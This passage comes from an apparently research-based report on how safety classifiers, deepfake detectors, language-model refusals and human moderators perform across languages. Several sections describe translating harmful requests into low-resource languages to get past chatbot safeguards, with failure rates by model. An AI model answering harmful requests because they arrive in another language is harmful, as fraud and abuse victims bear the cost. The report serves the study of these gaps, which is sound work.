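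PolyGuard provides the best evidence for the opposing view. Its 17 training languages included Arabic and Hindi, yet it ranked the test messages barely better than chance. The script could explain the Hindi result, but not the Arabic one. The translated training data may have taught it too little about how people express contempt in Arabic, or the model it was built on may have been weak in Arabic. Nobody has determined which explanation is right.

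If neglect is the main cause, more translation is the cheap remedy, but it probably isn't enough. Text by native speakers costs much more. More than 20 institutions worked on AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items of possible hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages. Another project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its test cases to 28 languages.

### False alarms about dialects

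Lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers also misjudge dialects of English. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 study, led by Maarten Sap, which found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the error was in the training labels. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its likely dialect. In another study, four models, including two commercial services, correctly classified only about 18 to 40% of harmless uses of slurs that a group has reclaimed.

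Requests that mix languages can trigger even more false alarms. Some chatbots' defences block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. One such filter blocked 87% of harmless requests in Bengali and 98% of those that mixed languages, according to Mustafa and Wu. Few researchers would have noticed, because only five of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed measure false positives systematically, and 18 don't account for dialects or mixed languages.

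False alarms are the greatest burden where a language has only one or two moderators to review them. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms but let through more abuse, often aimed at speakers of that language.

### No comparable test for scams

None of these comparisons covers fraud. Sabadin and colleagues looked for tests of scam, grooming or coercion detection that compare languages, or that pair harmful messages with harmless look-alikes, and found none in any language. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because a missed message most directly costs somebody money when it is fraudulent.

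Results on hate speech are a poor substitute for results on scams. Scams might be easier to catch across languages, since many follow a script and contain links, phone numbers or bank details that look the same in Tamil and English. They might also be harder, because a swindler posing as a daughter with a broken phone writes much what a real daughter would write, and a classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart. Sabadin and colleagues expect acts such as demanding payment or asking for secrecy to be easier to recognise across languages than particular words, but the tests needed to check this don't exist yet.

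### Detectors of cloned voices and fake video

Deepfake detectors look for traces that AI generators leave in sound or images, so language could affect them less than it affects text classifiers. Most studies of voice detectors report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged as fake. It is 0% for a perfect detector and 50% for one that guesses at random.

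In laboratory tests, deepfake detectors perform worse in languages they were not trained on. In *HQ-MPSD* (2025), which covers genuine recordings with fake passages spliced in, the best detector had an equal error rate of 0.29% in English, and every detector did considerably worse in seven languages it had not trained on. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that errors in six Asian languages rose with the language's distance from the training languages. For fake video of people talking, *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) reports that the performance of four detectors trained on English declined by 3 to 19% in Chinese and 10 to 13% in Spanish. Both languages are widely spoken, so the declines here depend on whether the detector was trained on the language rather than on the language's size.

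*SPADE* (2026), which covers partly fake speech in 12 languages, found that detectors performed much better on a new language than on a new voice generator. Training on several languages also helped. A detector trained on five other languages had an error rate of 8.9% on Japanese, compared with 12 to 29% for detectors trained on only one of the five.

Fake voices can be easier to detect in small languages than in large ones. El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFense*, compared voice detectors in 23 languages. With one widely used training set, German was the hardest language, with equal error rates of 29 to 36%, while Bulgarian, Estonian and Maltese were consistently easy. They suggest that fake voices in those three languages still contain detectable flaws. If so, poor voice generation gives Maltese speakers some protection, which will shrink as the generators improve. Training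 a detector on the language being tested did not guarantee accuracy. Detectors trained on one Chinese dataset did no better than chance on Chinese fakes, apparently because the generators differed. *BabelFake* (2026) found no consistently hardest language among five European ones in tests that combined sound and video.

Fake speech is much harder to detect in recordings from social media. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected genuine and fake recordings of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms. All eleven detectors they compared had equal error rates above 40%. One detector's rate was 0.15% on a standard laboratory test and 49.4% on these recordings. The table gives the rates for three detectors in six of the languages.

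| Language | AASIST | ML_SSLFG | ALLM4ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34% | 45% | 46% |
| Chinese | 52% | 39% | 49% |
| Portuguese | 40% | 35% | 49% |
| French | 16% | 80% | 43% |
| Hungarian | 5% | 33% | 35% |
| Hebrew | 45% | 1% | 44% |

Which languages are hard varies by detector, and the most extreme figures may be due to chance, since several languages had few recordings. English speakers get little advantage. Better training data reduced errors more than a change of language did. When Li and colleagues trained one detector on celebrities' speech instead of the standard laboratory set, its error rate fell from 49% to 28%.

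The error rates for Portuguese make it unsurprising that online detectors gave conflicting answers about the recording in Fortaleza. A journalist checking a suspicious voice clip in any of these languages would do better to find out who first posted it and whether anyone else was in the room than to rely on a detector.

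## Refusals by language models across languages

Language models can refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a fraud. Refusal happens before any harmful text is written, whereas a safety classifier checks text that already exists. If models refuse less often in the languages their developers tested least, offenders can get more help in those languages.

This could happen because models learn languages before they learn to refuse. A model learns its languages during pretraining, from huge amounts of text. Developers later teach it to refuse, using examples in fewer languages, as Mustafa and Wu point out. A model may therefore write good Swahili without having learned to refuse in Swahili.

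Sabadin and colleagues recount two early tests that found large gaps between languages. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which raised the rate at which the requests got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones. Newer models have since replaced those that both teams tested.

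### A test of 61 configurations in ten languages

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models from five developers on 315 harmful requests in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and sent every request ten times to each configuration, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and two human evaluators agreed with its grades on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

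The failure rate in this table is the share of harmful requests that a configuration answered unsafely, across all ten languages.

| Models (developer) | Base models | Configurations | Failure rate | Configurations that failed most in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok (xAI) | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
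| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the earlier studies. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek one, failed most in English. Zhang and colleagues call this the English reversal.

The figure of 22 overstates the evidence for the reversal because it counts four settings of one model as four independent tests. English was the worst language for six of the 16 base models. That is still more than the one or two expected if language made no difference, since English would then come last about one time in ten. DeepSeek adds little evidence, because a 3% failure rate amounts to about nine requests per language in a single model.

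The choice of model mattered more than the language. Even in Bengali, its safest language, Grok failed on 12.3% of requests, almost twice the overall failure rate of the least safe GPT configuration.

### How the study separated languages from models and prompts

A raw failure rate mixes up several causes. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time. AI systems take the place of the pupils, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The method assigns failures according to where they cluster:

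- A system that fails on many requests in every language gets a low score for general safety.
- A request that most systems fail on in English gets a high difficulty.
- If most systems do worse in Javanese on all kinds of requests, the difference counts as an effect of the language.
- If only one system does worse in Javanese, the difference counts as that system's own weakness in the language.
- If one request is unusually hard in Javanese, the difference counts as a gap specific to that request and language.

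In symbols, the probability of a safe response is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's general safety, $\delta$ is its adjustment for the language, $\beta$ is the request's difficulty in English, $\gamma$ is the language's own effect, and $\tau$ is the gap specific to the request and language. The factor $\alpha$ measures how sharply the request separates safer systems from less safe ones, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For example, with $\alpha = 1$, a system with $\theta = 2$ answers a request with $\beta = 0$ safely 88% of the time in English. In a language with $\gamma = 1$ and no other adjustments, this drops to 73%.

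This analysis attributed Grok's results to the system rather than to an unusually hard set of English questions. The versions of Grok that answer without reasoning first had an average safety score of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all systems. They were slightly safer in other languages than in English.

Models still had more trouble with particular requests in the lowest-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of the requests were harder for the models than in English, even after adjusting for the language's overall effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps clustered in requests about weapons and physical crimes such as theft, but ten of the 100 largest concerned fraud or deception. A model can therefore perform well on average in Javanese and still handle some kinds of request badly.

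Systems also responded less consistently in low-resource languages when given the same request repeatedly. A test that sends each request only once is therefore less reliable in those languages.

### Misunderstanding and poor translation

A model that can't read Javanese will not give useful criminal advice in it, so its answers may look safe only because it didn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for this by using another model to find responses that showed a failure to understand the language.

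| Language | Grok's failure rate | Responses showing misunderstanding | Failure rate without those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The last column also leaves out requests that the provider's own system blocked. Misunderstanding explains little of the reversal. About 30% of the Javanese responses would have to be misunderstandings to bring Javanese up to the English rate, and the check found 4%. However, the check would have missed subtler cases because it counted any response that engaged with the content as genuine. The team did not run a full check on DeepSeek or Claude.

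Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, but a few bad translations mattered a great deal. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found six severe errors among the requests with the largest gaps. One Bengali translation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming up a car. Systems failed on it 57% of the time, although the mistranslated question was largely harmless. Errors like this make systems look less safe in low-resource languages than they are.

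GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including a question about how to protect a credit card from criminals. The lower failure rates outside English may partly reflect needless refusals, which the study did not measure.

### How far the English reversal holds

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of 3,080 prompts, which its makers had machine-translated. English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but they were not the same 22. Eight of the 16 Grok configurations no longer failed most in English, and eight of the 12 GPT configurations now did. Only four of the ten languages appear in both sets, which may explain some of the change.

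The second test therefore supports the finding that models don't always refuse less in low-resource languages, but not the claim that OpenAI's models consistently refuse less in those languages and xAI's consistently refuse less in English.

Nobody has explained the reversal. The requests may work better in English because they were written in English, but then most systems should show the effect. Developers may also have balanced helpfulness and caution differently. Most of the models were small, fast versions such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku, and the results may not apply to the developers' strongest systems.

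*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), a smaller study that used larger models, also found that the effect of language depends on the developer. It tested three leading models of late 2025 on 60 harmful requests set in Nigeria, such as requests involving local fraud schemes. Native speakers drafted the Hausa versions. The table shows the share of safe responses.

| Model | English | Hausa |
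|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% |

The test used deliberately difficult wordings, so the overall levels are not comparable with Zhang's. Each percentage is based on 240 responses. GPT-5.1's drop is probably not due to chance, but the other two differences could be. The paper's figures are not fully consistent. The paper reports 18 cases that GPT-5.1 handled safely in English but not in Hausa, while its percentages imply at least 35.

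### Looking for refusals inside the model

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They studied open models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, and mainly examined the models' internal activity instead of grading their answers.

A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers at each of its layers. In English, harmful and harmless prompts produce reliably different lists, and earlier research linked this difference to refusal. Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the difference survives in another language:

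1. They averaged the numbers for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, $r_{\text{en}}$, is the English refusal direction.
2. They did the same in each African language, which gave a second direction, $r_{\text{L}}$.
3. They calculated how much of the English direction the other language retained:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{L}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100$$

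A score of 100% means that the full English signal is present, and a score of zero means that none of it is. A negative score means that harmful prompts push the model's activity the opposite way. These are the results for direct translations at one middle layer:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
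| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 scores are below 10%. The exception is Llama's score in Swahili, and native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused relatively well in Swahili. The scores do not follow the amount of text available in each language. Twi has far less text than Swahili but scored higher in two of the three models.

The internal signal predicts behaviour imperfectly. Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent. The likelihood averaged about 1% across the four languages. It was 0.2% in Swahili and highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, although Hausa had some of the weakest internal signals. The measure misses refusals in unexpected words or in the wrong language, and they gave no English figure, so it is unclear how much this lowered the average.

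### Why the two studies disagree

The models are probably the main reason. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial systems sold worldwide. Oppong and colleagues note that developers do not specifically train open models of this size to be safe in African languages, so a weak refusal signal in Twi is unsurprising. Oppong and colleagues also cite research that found a shared refusal direction in languages that had received safety training, which suggests that the gap comes from a lack of such training rather than from the languages themselves.

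The two studies also differ in the languages they test. Swahili is the only low-resource language in both, and even for Swahili the results depend on the model. None of Zhang's languages is as poorly served as Twi.

The translated prompts hid little weakness that local wording would have revealed. When Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite the translations to fit local life, the retained share changed by at most about three percentage points. The direct translations produced a slightly stronger refusal signal in Hausa and Twi, while the pattern in Amharic and Swahili varied by model.

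How each study defined failure matters more. Zhang and colleagues graded whether answers were harmful and excluded incoherent ones. Oppong and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal as a failure. In Twi, one model copied the prompt or inserted Bible verses, and Amharic answers often broke down into corrupted script. A request written in Twi for help with a crime might therefore count as a failure even if the model gave no help. Mistral's Swahili answers were more worrying, because at least one complied with a harmful request in fluent, grammatical sentences.

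Better evidence would come from having native speakers of Twi, Hausa and Amharic write harmful and harmless requests for the leading commercial models and grade the answers. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, took a step in this direction by testing matched requests in English and four West African languages, and found that models frequently failed to refuse requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala that they refused in English.

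So far, the claim that harmful requests succeed more often in languages with less human monitoring holds for some models but not others. The amount of text in a language does not reliably predict how often a given model will refuse requests in it.

### The languages offenders use

A weakness in Hausa or Javanese does more damage if offenders exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped, and OpenAI sometimes names the language the offenders wrote their requests in. It does so for six operations in two 2026 reports, the first four in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* and the last two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.

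| Operation | Language of requests | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| Fake consulting firm | Chinese | US officials and analysts |
| Campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader | Mostly Russian, one user in English | Argentina |
| Articles praising Russia | Mostly English, some Russian | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| Posts linked to the Rybar network | Mostly Russian | Readers of Russian, English and Spanish |
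| Comments against data centres | Chinese | Americans and overseas Chinese |
| Comments against US tariffs | Chinese | Several countries, including the US and Taiwan |

All six groups wrote in Chinese, Russian or English. Other reports fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts used to seek help with phishing, and according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), the same report covers Russian- and Korean-language groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several hackers as speakers of Russian, Ukrainian, Chinese or French, but a Ukrainian speaker may well write to a chatbot in English.

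The simplest explanation is that offenders write in the languages they work in. Fluent Chinese speakers have little reason to write a request in Javanese if the model already helps them in Chinese. If that is typical, weaker refusals in small languages have so far contributed little to total harm.

The evidence for this is weak, however. If a fifth of all operations used low-resource languages, six cases chosen at random would still include no such operations about a quarter of the time. Developers may also be worse at noticing misuse in those languages, just as their classifiers are less accurate in some of them. If developers caught 5% of the operations in low-resource languages and 50% of the others, six detected cases would include none in low-resource languages 86% of the time. Anthropic also published its most notable and novel cases rather than a random sample, and state propaganda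 is more likely to make such a list than a small local fraud.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing how many accounts they ban and how many are active in each language. They would also need to plant test cases in each language to find out how much misuse their monitoring misses.

### Requests that no model would refuse

Refusal rates matter less when the request looks harmless. A group that probably operated from Cambodia ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. OpenAI reported that the group's workers used ChatGPT to write and translate emotional messages, and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Another group posed as American lawyers and most often used ChatGPT to translate its conversations with victims. A model has little reason to refuse an affectionate message or a polite letter in any language. In frauds like these,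 a model's fluency in the victim's language helps the offender more than any gap in refusals between languages.

Determined groups can also go elsewhere after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports described other operations that relied on Chinese models running on local computers. The campaign attracted almost no attention, and its YouTube videos had single-digit views.

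Harmful requests in Hausa are more likely to come from local offenders than from foreign propagandists. A swindler in northern Nigeria who works in Hausa will probably use it with a chatbot too, and would benefit from weak refusals without looking for them. Ordinary speakers are also at risk, because Deng and colleagues found the higher rate of harmful answers even among users who were not trying to get around the safeguards. A distressed teenager who asks about self-harm in a small language may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks in English.

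## Moderators and volunteer editors in small languages

Someone who reads the language may still notice a harmful post that a classifier missed or a language model helped write. On social media that person is often a paid moderator, and on Wikipedia a volunteer editor. Many small languages have very few of either, but the number of speakers is a poor predictor of how many a language has.

### Moderators by language in the EU

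The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compiles the moderator figures below, which cover July to December 2025. The Facebook user numbers come from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and cover the first half of that year. Facebook and Instagram share moderators.

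| Language | Facebook users (millions) | Facebook and Instagram moderators | Per million Facebook users | TikTok moderators | YouTube moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany and Austria) | 37.1 | 659 | 17.8 | 366 | 316 |
| Polish | 24.5 | 126 | 5.1 | 50 | 291 |
| Danish | 4.4 | 25 | 5.7 | 11 | 24 |
| Slovak | 3.3 | 61 | 18.5 | 23 | 5 |
| Latvian | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 | 5 | 19 |
| Maltese | under 1 | 1 | over 1 | 0 | 0 |

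German has about ten times as many moderators per Facebook user as Latvian, which fits the claim. But Slovak has slightly more per user than German, and Polish, with over 24 million users, has about as few per user as Danish.

The order also changes between platforms. YouTube has 19 Latvian moderators, or about ten per million residents of Latvia, compared with about three per million in Germany and Austria. Dividing by residents is safer than dividing by users because YouTube's user counts are unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) point out in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

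Some very large languages are thinly monitored too. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that languages spoken mainly in the Global South, such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, had on average 55% as many moderators per post as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. These three languages together have more than a billion speakers, so they could account for far more of the total harm than Latvian or Maltese.

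### What the counts leave out

A moderator who speaks three languages can be counted three times in figures broken down by language. Snapchat's language figures add up to 1,939, but the company reported only 1,430 moderators. X reported 1,088 English-speaking moderators out of a total of 1,059, which is impossible if both figures cover the same staff.

The reports don't have to give working hours either, and Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes that no minimum applies. Someone who reviews Danish posts for a few hours a month can count as a Danish moderator. Two full-time Latvian moderators who never worked at the same time would cover only 80 of the 168 hours in a week. A fake posted on a Friday night could stay up until Monday before a moderator who reads Latvian saw it. The number of moderators per user doesn't show this problem, which is worst in the smallest languages. Malta's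 single moderator may serve fewer users than each of Latvia's two, but nobody takes over when that person is ill.

Moderators may also cover other countries. Meta's 1,923 Portuguese-speaking moderators would come to almost 250 per million Facebook users in Portugal, but most Portuguese speakers live outside the EU, and the same moderators handle posts from there too. In early 2024 TikTok's eight Croatian moderators also covered posts in Serbian, according to Euronews (2024).

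Staff who can't read a language may judge a machine translation instead, which can change their decision. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports a survey in which English-speaking reviewers rated the harmfulness of translated Mandarin posts differently from native Mandarin speakers.

A shortage of moderators matters more for some harms than for others. In the first half of 2025, automated tools made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU, but only 54% of those for fraud and deception and 15% of those for bullying and harassment. Spam, which mostly doesn't need to be read, raised the overall figure. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material, such as nudity, that they can judge whatever the language.

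According to the same report, Facebook later restored 18.5% of the German posts that its automated tools had removed, but only 10.2% of the Latvian posts and 6.4% of the Estonian ones. Maltese had the highest rate, at 24.7%. The lower rates for Latvian and Estonian could mean that the tools made fewer mistakes in those languages, or that fewer people were available to correct them. The figures also don't measure how many harmful posts stayed up.

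### Fewer moderators and more AI

According to Social Media Today, Meta has since cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to about 5,900, the figure in its report for the first half of 2026. TikTok made its cuts earlier. It had 6,354 EU moderators in 2024 and 3,738 for 189 million users in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous six months (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs of hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as the platforms turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere.

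Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages previously. It will hand over enforcement to the new systems only where they have consistently done better in tests. One of them stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught.

Meta reports results by type of violation but not by language, and safety classifiers that cover a language can still miss most of the hate speech in it. A mediocre system could still improve moderation in a language that has two moderators or none. Moderation would suffer more in a language like Slovak if AI replaced a fairly large team of people who read it well.

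### Moderation work outside Europe

No comparable law reveals how many moderators read Tamil or Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), written for the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with moderators, company representatives, activists and users, and on a survey of 562 frequent social media users. It covers Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili and Tamil, which have 80 to 100 million speakers each, and Quechua, which has about 10 million.

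The contractors Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix dominate moderation in these languages. Moderators spend long hours on disturbing material for low pay, with few breaks and little psychological support. Employers often assign moderators from one country to posts from the whole region, which leads to many mistakes. A Moroccan, for example, may have to judge a Tunisian joke in a dialect with different vocabulary. Some moderators receive English posts from around the world, whether or not they know anything about the places concerned.

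Headcount is a weak measure of monitoring capacity, because ten moderators who share a user's dialect may catch more than thirty who don't. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their native language, and Elswah and colleagues found that its users were largely satisfied. It is unclear whether this method would work on a platform the size of Facebook.

Some users posted in Quechua rather than Spanish to avoid removals they considered unfair, because Quechua posts often went unmoderated. This is direct evidence that people notice gaps in moderation and use them. A scammer could do the same, but would no longer reach most Spanish-speaking victims.

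The interviews and survey help explain how errors arise, but they don't measure how common errors are, since the users were reporting their own experience. Many users complained that content was wrongly removed, especially in Tamil and Quechua, and that hate speech stayed up. More moderation of the same quality could therefore lead to more wrongful removals.

Money partly explains the neglect. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that companies invest little in moderation for less profitable markets, and that more data alone would not fix systems designed around English. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* makes a similar argument about Africa. Neither explains why Facebook has proportionally more than three times as many moderators for Slovak as for Polish, though the Polish market is much larger.

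### Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

The two best-known failures of moderation in local languages happened before generative AI was widely used. In Myanmar, where Facebook was many people's main route to the internet, hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, spread on the platform for years. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two people reviewing problematic posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. By mid-2018 a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar's 18 million users.

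Sabadin and colleagues recount that an assessment commissioned by Facebook found the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Some of this was organised deception that required time and staff but no AI. The *New York Times* reported in October 2018 that military personnel had secretly run pages that posed as fan sites for pop stars and other celebrities, then used them to spread anti-Rohingya propaganda.

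Thin moderation on Facebook contributed to the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, but it was one cause among several. United Nations investigators blamed the army for the killings and expulsions of 2017, which drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Facebook's ranking algorithms also promoted posts that provoked strong reactions. In 2018, Facebook had 60 Burmese-language reviewers, or 3.3 per million users, more than the 1.8 per million it had for Latvian in 2025. Latvia has had no comparable violence, because the harm an undetected post does depends heavily on what is happening in the country.

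Northern Ethiopia was at war from November 2020 to November 2022. Amnesty International concluded in 2023 that Meta had failed to detect and respond properly to posts against Tigrayans, and that its algorithms had amplified them. Only about a tenth of Ethiopians used Facebook, and the war itself, including a blockade that kept out food and medicine, caused most of the deaths. Better moderation in Amharic and Tigrinya could not have stopped the war, but it might have prevented particular attacks on people named in posts.

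### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Wikipedia has no paid moderators. Volunteers write the articles in each language edition and elect or appoint fellow volunteers as administrators, who can delete pages. This works only if enough volunteers can read what others add.

About 57,000 people speak Greenlandic. The Greenlandic Wikipedia started around 2003 and had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language in Copenhagen, became its administrator about 18 years later. Wehr found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the articles, and he suspected that only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed (Jacob Judah, *MIT Technology Review*, September 2025).

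A growing number of the articles appeared to be pasted-in machine translations. They contained basic grammatical errors, meaningless words and, in places, random strings of letters. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted almost everything and tried to start again.

The deletions did not solve the problem, because anyone with a translation tool or chatbot could produce a new article in a minute, while Wehr had to read it, work out what it was meant to say and decide whether to rewrite or remove it. Few native speakers joined. Wehr eventually asked for the edition to be closed, and the volunteer committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions agreed in September 2025, partly because AI tools kept producing nonsense that could misrepresent Greenlandic.

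The committee's decision protects readers from new errors but also removes a place where Greenlanders could have published. A larger group of fluent editors would have made closure unnecessary.

### Other Wikipedias

A few committed readers can be enough to monitor a Wikipedia edition when they control what gets added. Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers, less than 1% as many as Greenlandic. Its Wikipedia still has more than 6,400 articles, and Judah reported that a fluent speaker checks each one. The edition grew out of a wider campaign to revive the language, so its community existed before the articles did.

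People can also fill a Wikipedia edition with bad text without AI. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles for the Scots Wikipedia, largely by respelling English. Scots has over a million speakers, but for years hardly any of them checked the articles.

English Wikipedia, by contrast, has many editors but also a heavy load of AI-generated text. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran AI-text detectors, set to flag 1% of articles written before ChatGPT, on new articles from August 2024. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of German, French and Italian ones. At roughly 500 new English articles a day, 5% is about 9,000 a year, or six times as many articles as the Greenlandic Wikipedia had when Wehr took over.

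The English edition had a higher rate of AI articles than the three other languages tested, and it likely has far more of them in total. The study did not cover any very small edition, where the rate may be much higher. Volunteers working on four African languages told Judah that 40 to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed the AI's output, such as invented references or sentences in which a chatbot addresses its user. Later that year, editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. A small edition could quickly copy both rules, and an outsider could check for invented references, but only someone who knows Greenlandic can recognise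 fluent-looking nonsense in that language.

### Deception, error or neglect

Most people who pasted translations into the Greenlandic Wikipedia probably thought they were helping and couldn't tell that the text was bad. The errors still misled readers, and they survived because no one was there to catch them, which supports the idea that bad material lasts longer where monitoring is thin. Because little of this was deception, the case doesn't show that deceivers seek out small languages.

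Some cases are deliberate, but the clearest ones predate generative AI and don't all involve small communities. A group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade and slanted its history articles towards the far right. An assessment for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, confirmed this in 2021. Croatian has several million speakers, and the edition had people who could read every article, but the administrators with the power to correct the articles were the ones deceiving readers.

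The Chinese Wikipedia had a similar gap in a narrow subject, even though Chinese is one of the world's largest languages. An editor known as Zhemao spent about ten years inventing medieval Russian history in more than 200 connected articles. A novelist exposed the hoax in 2022 after trying to check its sources. Many editors could read the articles, but few knew enough Russian history to doubt them. AI now makes such hoaxes much quicker to write in any language.

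### Bad text as training data

Errors in a small Wikipedia could also make later AI systems worse, in a loop:

1. Someone uses a poor translation tool to write articles in a small language.
2. Developers collect those articles as training data, because they have little other text in the language.
3. The next model learns the errors and repeats them.
4. People use that model to write more articles.

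The first two steps certainly happen. Judah cited German researchers who found in 2022 that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 under-resourced languages. Deleting bad articles doesn't remove them from copies that developers have already downloaded. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022) audited multilingual training collections and found at least 15 language collections with no usable text.

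Laboratory experiments support the third step. In a *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and the output deteriorated over the generations. But a developer would normally keep the older human text and add to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that doing so prevented the steady decline.

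That remedy depends on having enough good text to begin with. If a language has a million words of good text online, a thousand machine-written articles of a thousand words each would make up half of the total. In a collection of a trillion English words, the same number of words would be one part in a million.

Nobody has demonstrated the whole loop in Greenlandic or any other small language. Judah found that neither Google Translate nor ChatGPT could count to ten in proper Greenlandic, which fits the theory, but a shortage of good text would produce the same failure without any contamination. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one model with the suspect articles and another without them, then asking native speakers to grade the output without telling them which model produced it.

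## Two public bodies with weak identity checks

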